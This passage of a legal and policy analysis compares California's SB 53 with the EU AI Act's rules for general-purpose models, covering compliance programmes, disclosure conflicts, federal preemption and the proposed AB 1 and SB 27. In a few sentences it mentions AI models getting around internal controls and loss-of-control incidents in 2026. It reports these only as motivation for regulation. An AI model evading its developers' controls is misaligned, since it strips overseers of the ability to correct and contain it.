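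EU rules do not qualify, however strict they are, because they are not federal. They would probably also fail the equivalence test, because they have no counterpart to California's deception category. Under the closing provisions of SB 53, in AGORA's copy, the law's duties are "cumulative with" duties under other laws and do not relieve anyone of those other duties.

The EU does not recognise Californian filings either, as neither Article 55 nor the Code's safety chapter gives them any special status. Providers may demonstrate compliance by methods other than the Code, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), so a company that does not rely on the Code could submit its Californian framework as evidence. The Commission would then judge the framework against Article 55 as it would any other document. Article 39 of the AI Act allows assessment bodies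 from countries that have an agreement with the EU to check high-risk systems, but the Act has no equivalent for general-purpose models.

Work done to comply with EU rules can still count informally in California. A large developer's framework must describe how it incorporates international standards, and a developer that has signed the Code will naturally want to mention it there. Writing "We comply with the Code" could turn every measure in the Code into a promise that the Attorney General can enforce, while "We draw on the Code's standards when we design evaluations" commits the developer to much less.

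### Building to the EU standard everywhere

The simplest arrangement is to apply the European rules to every model and publish the resulting framework in California. CSIS concludes that no American state's law covers models, risks and harms as broadly as the EU's. Staff would have one set of instructions, and a model built for American customers would need little extra work if the company later sold it in Europe. The company would also be better prepared if California tightened its law.

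The drawback of a single programme is that it includes work no law requires. Even a model sold only in the United States would go through the Code's full assessment, with outside evaluators and perhaps four weeks of testing.

This arrangement also leaves gaps, because complying with the European rules does not produce the internal-use summaries, public transparency report or notices to staff of their whistleblower rights that California requires. A greater danger is that a voluntary promise made in Europe becomes enforceable in California once the company publishes it in its framework.

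Suppose a company has four models and promises to run a lighter test on each of them, for each of the Code's four risks, every quarter. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 tests a year. If each test has a 99% chance of taking place on time, and delays are independent, the chance of missing at least one deadline is:

1 − 0.99^64 ≈ 47%

Suppose a company's framework commits it to 64 tests and it runs one of them late. In the EU, the company would record the late test, explain it and correct the problem, and the Commission would mainly want to know whether it had assessed its risks adequately. In California, the late test could be a violation with a penalty of up to $1 million, even if the other 63 were on time and the late one found nothing. A company that uses the European standard everywhere should therefore still write a shorter framework for California.

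### Keeping separate programmes

A company could instead give each law its own team, tests and documents. It would then commit in each framework only to what that law requires. If Congress overrode SB 53, the company could end its Californian programme without changing the European one. Anthropic and OpenAI already keep separate legal documents for California, though they do not necessarily test their models twice.

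Testing a model twice is expensive, and time is often the scarcest resource. SecureBio had less than three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra before its final report, so a second team would have had to compete with SecureBio for access to the model and the engineers.

Separate programmes fail when their accounts of the model stop matching. Suppose both teams test a safety filter in April and find that it works. On 10 May an outside evaluator shows the European team how to defeat it, and that team amends its draft Model Report. The Californian team never hears of this and publishes the April results on 1 June. Its statement matches its own records, but the company already knew that the filter could be defeated. A court might well find that the statement was not "reasonable under the circumstances", as the exception for honest mistakes requires.

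### Sharing tests and records

In the third arrangement, one team tests every model to the Code's standard and keeps the combined register, while two smaller groups each prepare the filings for one law. The facts about a model are the same under both laws, which differ mainly in who must receive those facts, how soon and in how much detail. Writing a second document also costs far less than running a second set of tests.

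A shared programme also makes it easier to adapt to new laws. Reason Foundation warns of a growing patchwork of rules as states adopt their own definitions of frontier AI. But all nine frameworks that CSIS compares include the same four duties: to have a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. A new law is therefore more likely to require another filing or a shorter deadline than a new kind of test.

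New York's RAISE Act requires incident reports within 72 hours, so a company it covers has less time to decide whether to report than under California's 15-day rule or the Code's five-day rule for cyberattacks. Illinois requires third-party evaluation, so a company covered there may no longer be able to rely on the Code's exemptions from outside testing. A company can make both changes within a shared programme without adding a new team.

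The main burden is maintaining a list of which test or record satisfies each duty, and revising it whenever a law changes. The law firm Freshfields similarly advises companies subject to both laws to address the differences between them while recognising what they have in common.

A shared programme also spreads errors. If faulty software scored 12 successful hacking attempts as failures, the same wrong result would reach the AI Office, the public and Cal OES. Two separate programmes might have produced different results, which would have exposed the fault. A company can partly reduce this risk by having staff outside the core team rescore a sample. In a test of 100 tasks, a random sample of 20 would have about a 94% chance of including at least one of the 12 errors.

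Copying text between filings is another risk, because a paragraph from the Model Report could put a trade secret or an unintended promise into a public document. A lawyer who knows the Californian rules should approve everything the company publishes under them, even if the facts come from the shared record. With these precautions, it is best for most companies under both laws to share tests and records but write separate documents.

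### Real conflicts and how to handle them

Where the laws differ, a company can usually satisfy both by meeting the stricter rule. For example, it can send reports to the AI Office and Cal OES on the same day, even though California would allow it more time. The laws conflict only when complying with one would breach the other or defeat its purpose.

The two laws come closest to conflicting over disclosure. A signatory gives the AI Office almost everything about a model's risks in confidence, while SB 53 requires the company to publish its framework, subject to limits on what it can redact. The company is free to publish its own information, so the difficulty is what it may leave out. SB 53 allows redactions necessary "to comply with any federal or state law", but does not mention foreign law.

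Suppose a company's European framework names the employees responsible for each risk, and EU data protection law prevents the company from publishing their names. If the company used the same document in California, it could not cite EU law to justify removing the names. It can avoid this problem by leaving names out of the Californian framework from the start, since SB 53 requires only a description of its governance practices. Names, detailed security plans and similar material can go in a confidential annex for the AI Office. The annex must not contain anything that SB 53 requires in the framework, because the published version would then be incomplete.

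An evaluator may find a flaw in a safeguard just before launch, when the Californian transparency report is due but the company has not had time to fix the problem. The company can leave out technical details that attackers could use, but it should not claim that the safeguard works. It could say, "Testing found a weakness in one filter, and we have restricted the affected feature", if that is true. This would inform the public without explaining the attack.

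An American lawsuit may also require a company to preserve conversations that it would normally delete under the GDPR. The GDPR allows companies to keep personal data that they need for legal claims, so a company can usually meet both obligations by preserving only the relevant conversations and restricting access to them.

The hardest conflicts involve US federal law, not California's. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the federal government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. While such an order applies, a developer cannot give a European evaluator the access the Code requires or the Commission may demand. The developer could seek an exemption, look for evaluators the order allows, or delay the model's release in the EU. The Code lets signatories redact a Model Report for national security reasons, but that does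 not clearly excuse them from providing access to the model.

According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, the law does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it or that it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal government entity. Article 55 of the EU AI Act has no comparable exception for foreign law.

### What could displace California's rules

President Donald Trump's administration has sought to have federal law override state AI laws, which is called preemption, but has not yet achieved this for SB 53. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation but dropped it. That December, Trump signed an executive order on a national AI policy framework. According to CSIS, the order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous AI laws".

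An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The task force would have to persuade a court that a federal statute or the Constitution overrides SB 53. The funding limits would put pressure on California but would not release any company from its duties. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that SB 53 remains in force and that the Attorney General's office is still monitoring compliance.

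A federal statute would be a more serious threat. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which would set up a federal framework and, for three years after enactment, preempt state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody has formally introduced the draft, and the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

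If the draft became law in that form, the Californian duties most at risk would be those closest to model development, such as the framework and the internal-use summaries. The state's unfair competition law would probably survive, because it applies to every business and does not specifically regulate AI. The Attorney General could then still use it to sue over misleading safety claims. SB 53's own ban on such claims is harder to classify, because it concerns what companies say about models as well as how they develop them.

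A company should also keep its Californian programme. If Congress enacted the draft on 1 July 2027, preemption would end on 1 July 2030. SB 53 could then apply again unless California had repealed it or Congress had extended the preemption. During preemption, the company could suspend the affected filings but continue the shared tests and records, which it would need for the EU anyway.

CSIS reports that an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the federal government access to their models before release. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation also has voluntary agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release.

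Voluntary arrangements do not preempt any law, but they could affect both parts of the programme. Federal test results could support the Code's risk assessment, but the center concentrates on capabilities and national security, so the company might still need another evaluator for a risk such as harmful manipulation. In California, a developer's promise to submit every model for federal testing would become enforceable if the developer included it in its SB 53 framework. If the federal government later issued guidance with strict enough incident rules, Cal OES could designate that guidance under section 22757.13(h).

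### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

Ziosi and co-authors write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter" of American AI regulation. In August 2026, OpenAI became the first major developer to ask for changes to the law, proposing that it require companies to monitor models during training and evaluation. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development, to stop models from getting around internal controls. Both proposals would bring California closer to the EU AI Act's Article 55, which requires adequate cybersecurity and covers risks that stem from a model's development.

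OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. The company calls its strategy "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become a national standard. Nathan Calvin of Encode, quoted by The Next Web, called this "kinda like normal federalism", but welcomed OpenAI's acknowledgement that a model can be dangerous before release.

An obvious objection to expensive rules is that they protect established companies. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, warned that such costs could create a regulatory "moat" around companies like OpenAI. He also accepted that the protections might be necessary even if they benefited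 OpenAI. Limiting a rule to large developers would answer much of the objection.

The legislature was then in the last days of its session. It did pass other AI bills. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reported that by mid-September Newsom had signed several on chatbots and independent audits. The more ambitious changes to SB 53 came in the next session.

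### AB 1 and SB 27

On 7 December 2026, the first day of the new session, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would rewrite SB 53. Her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) summarises the main provisions. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's reading of the bill, adds that it would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations and treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops more capable AI, as a catastrophic risk. *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026) reports the new threshold for deaths and injuries.

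| Subject | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 | 10^25, which the provider can contest |
| Large developer | Group revenue above $500 million | Spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development | No such category |
| Risk assessment before release | As the framework promises | Compulsory | Compulsory |
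| Risk assessment before internal use | As the framework promises | Compulsory | Required by the Code only where the risk rules reach that use |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | One death or serious injury | No fixed number |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
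| Outside evaluators | Optional | The state assigns them to large developers | The company chooses them under the Code |
| Power to stop a model | None | Cal OES can issue emergency orders | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it |

Four of these changes would bring California's law closer to the EU's: the compute threshold, the compulsory assessments, the lower threshold for harm and the power to stop a model. The 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier worked cases, which took 1.8 × 10^25 operations to train, would come under California's law for the first time. Some differences would remain. For example, a death caused by a model's bad medical advice might still not count under California's law, because lowering the number of deaths required does not by itself widen the kinds of incident on the state's list.

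The new definition of a large developer could add some companies and remove others. A company with $100 million in revenue that spent $150 million on frontier research would become a large developer. A retail group with $600 million in revenue that spent $60 million on such research would no longer be one, although it would still have the duties that apply to every frontier developer.

AB 1 would be stricter than the EU on reporting and evaluators. The bill would expand the incident rules to cover loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026. If it had applied in July, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack to California within 24 hours, compared with five days under the Code. If the bill became law, a shared programme would need staff on call who could file a short first report before the investigation was complete. It would also have to accommodate evaluators the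 company had not chosen.

Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, has no close European counterpart. It would require developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide computing power among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, and independent evaluators would verify the figures. According to Newsweek, Cal OES could limit the computing power used for frontier research, set a minimum share for reducing risks, and delay or limit a company's internal use of models that automate AI research.

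Neither law currently requires such accounts, so a shared programme would have to start recording the purpose of each computing job. Some jobs would be hard to classify, such as training that makes a model both safer and more useful.

Percentage limits also have a weakness, because they change how a company divides its computing power without necessarily slowing its research. If Cal OES capped research at 40% of a company's computing power, a company with 100 units could use 40 for research, but if it doubled its total to 200, it could use 80. Mowshowitz reports that the bill could also allow speed limits and even absolute limits on advances in capability. He supports both bills because he thinks automated AI research may be less than a year away, but a year earlier he would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27, for fear that it would be implemented poorly or too aggressively.

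Both bills may have better prospects than CSIS's analysis might suggest. It found that the strictest state bills had failed while moderate ones became law, but it ends in June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, and the politics have changed since. Attorney General Bonta sponsors both bills, and the Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas, is a co-author of AB 1. AB 1 seems more likely to pass in something like its present form, since it mostly extends duties that California or the EU already imposes.

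The legislature returns on 4 January 2027, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra would sign or veto the bills. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, but an urgency clause could bring that forward. Lost Coast Outpost reports that Newsom also planned an executive order in December to start the administrative work before the bills pass. Companies may therefore have less time to prepare than the legislative calendar suggests.
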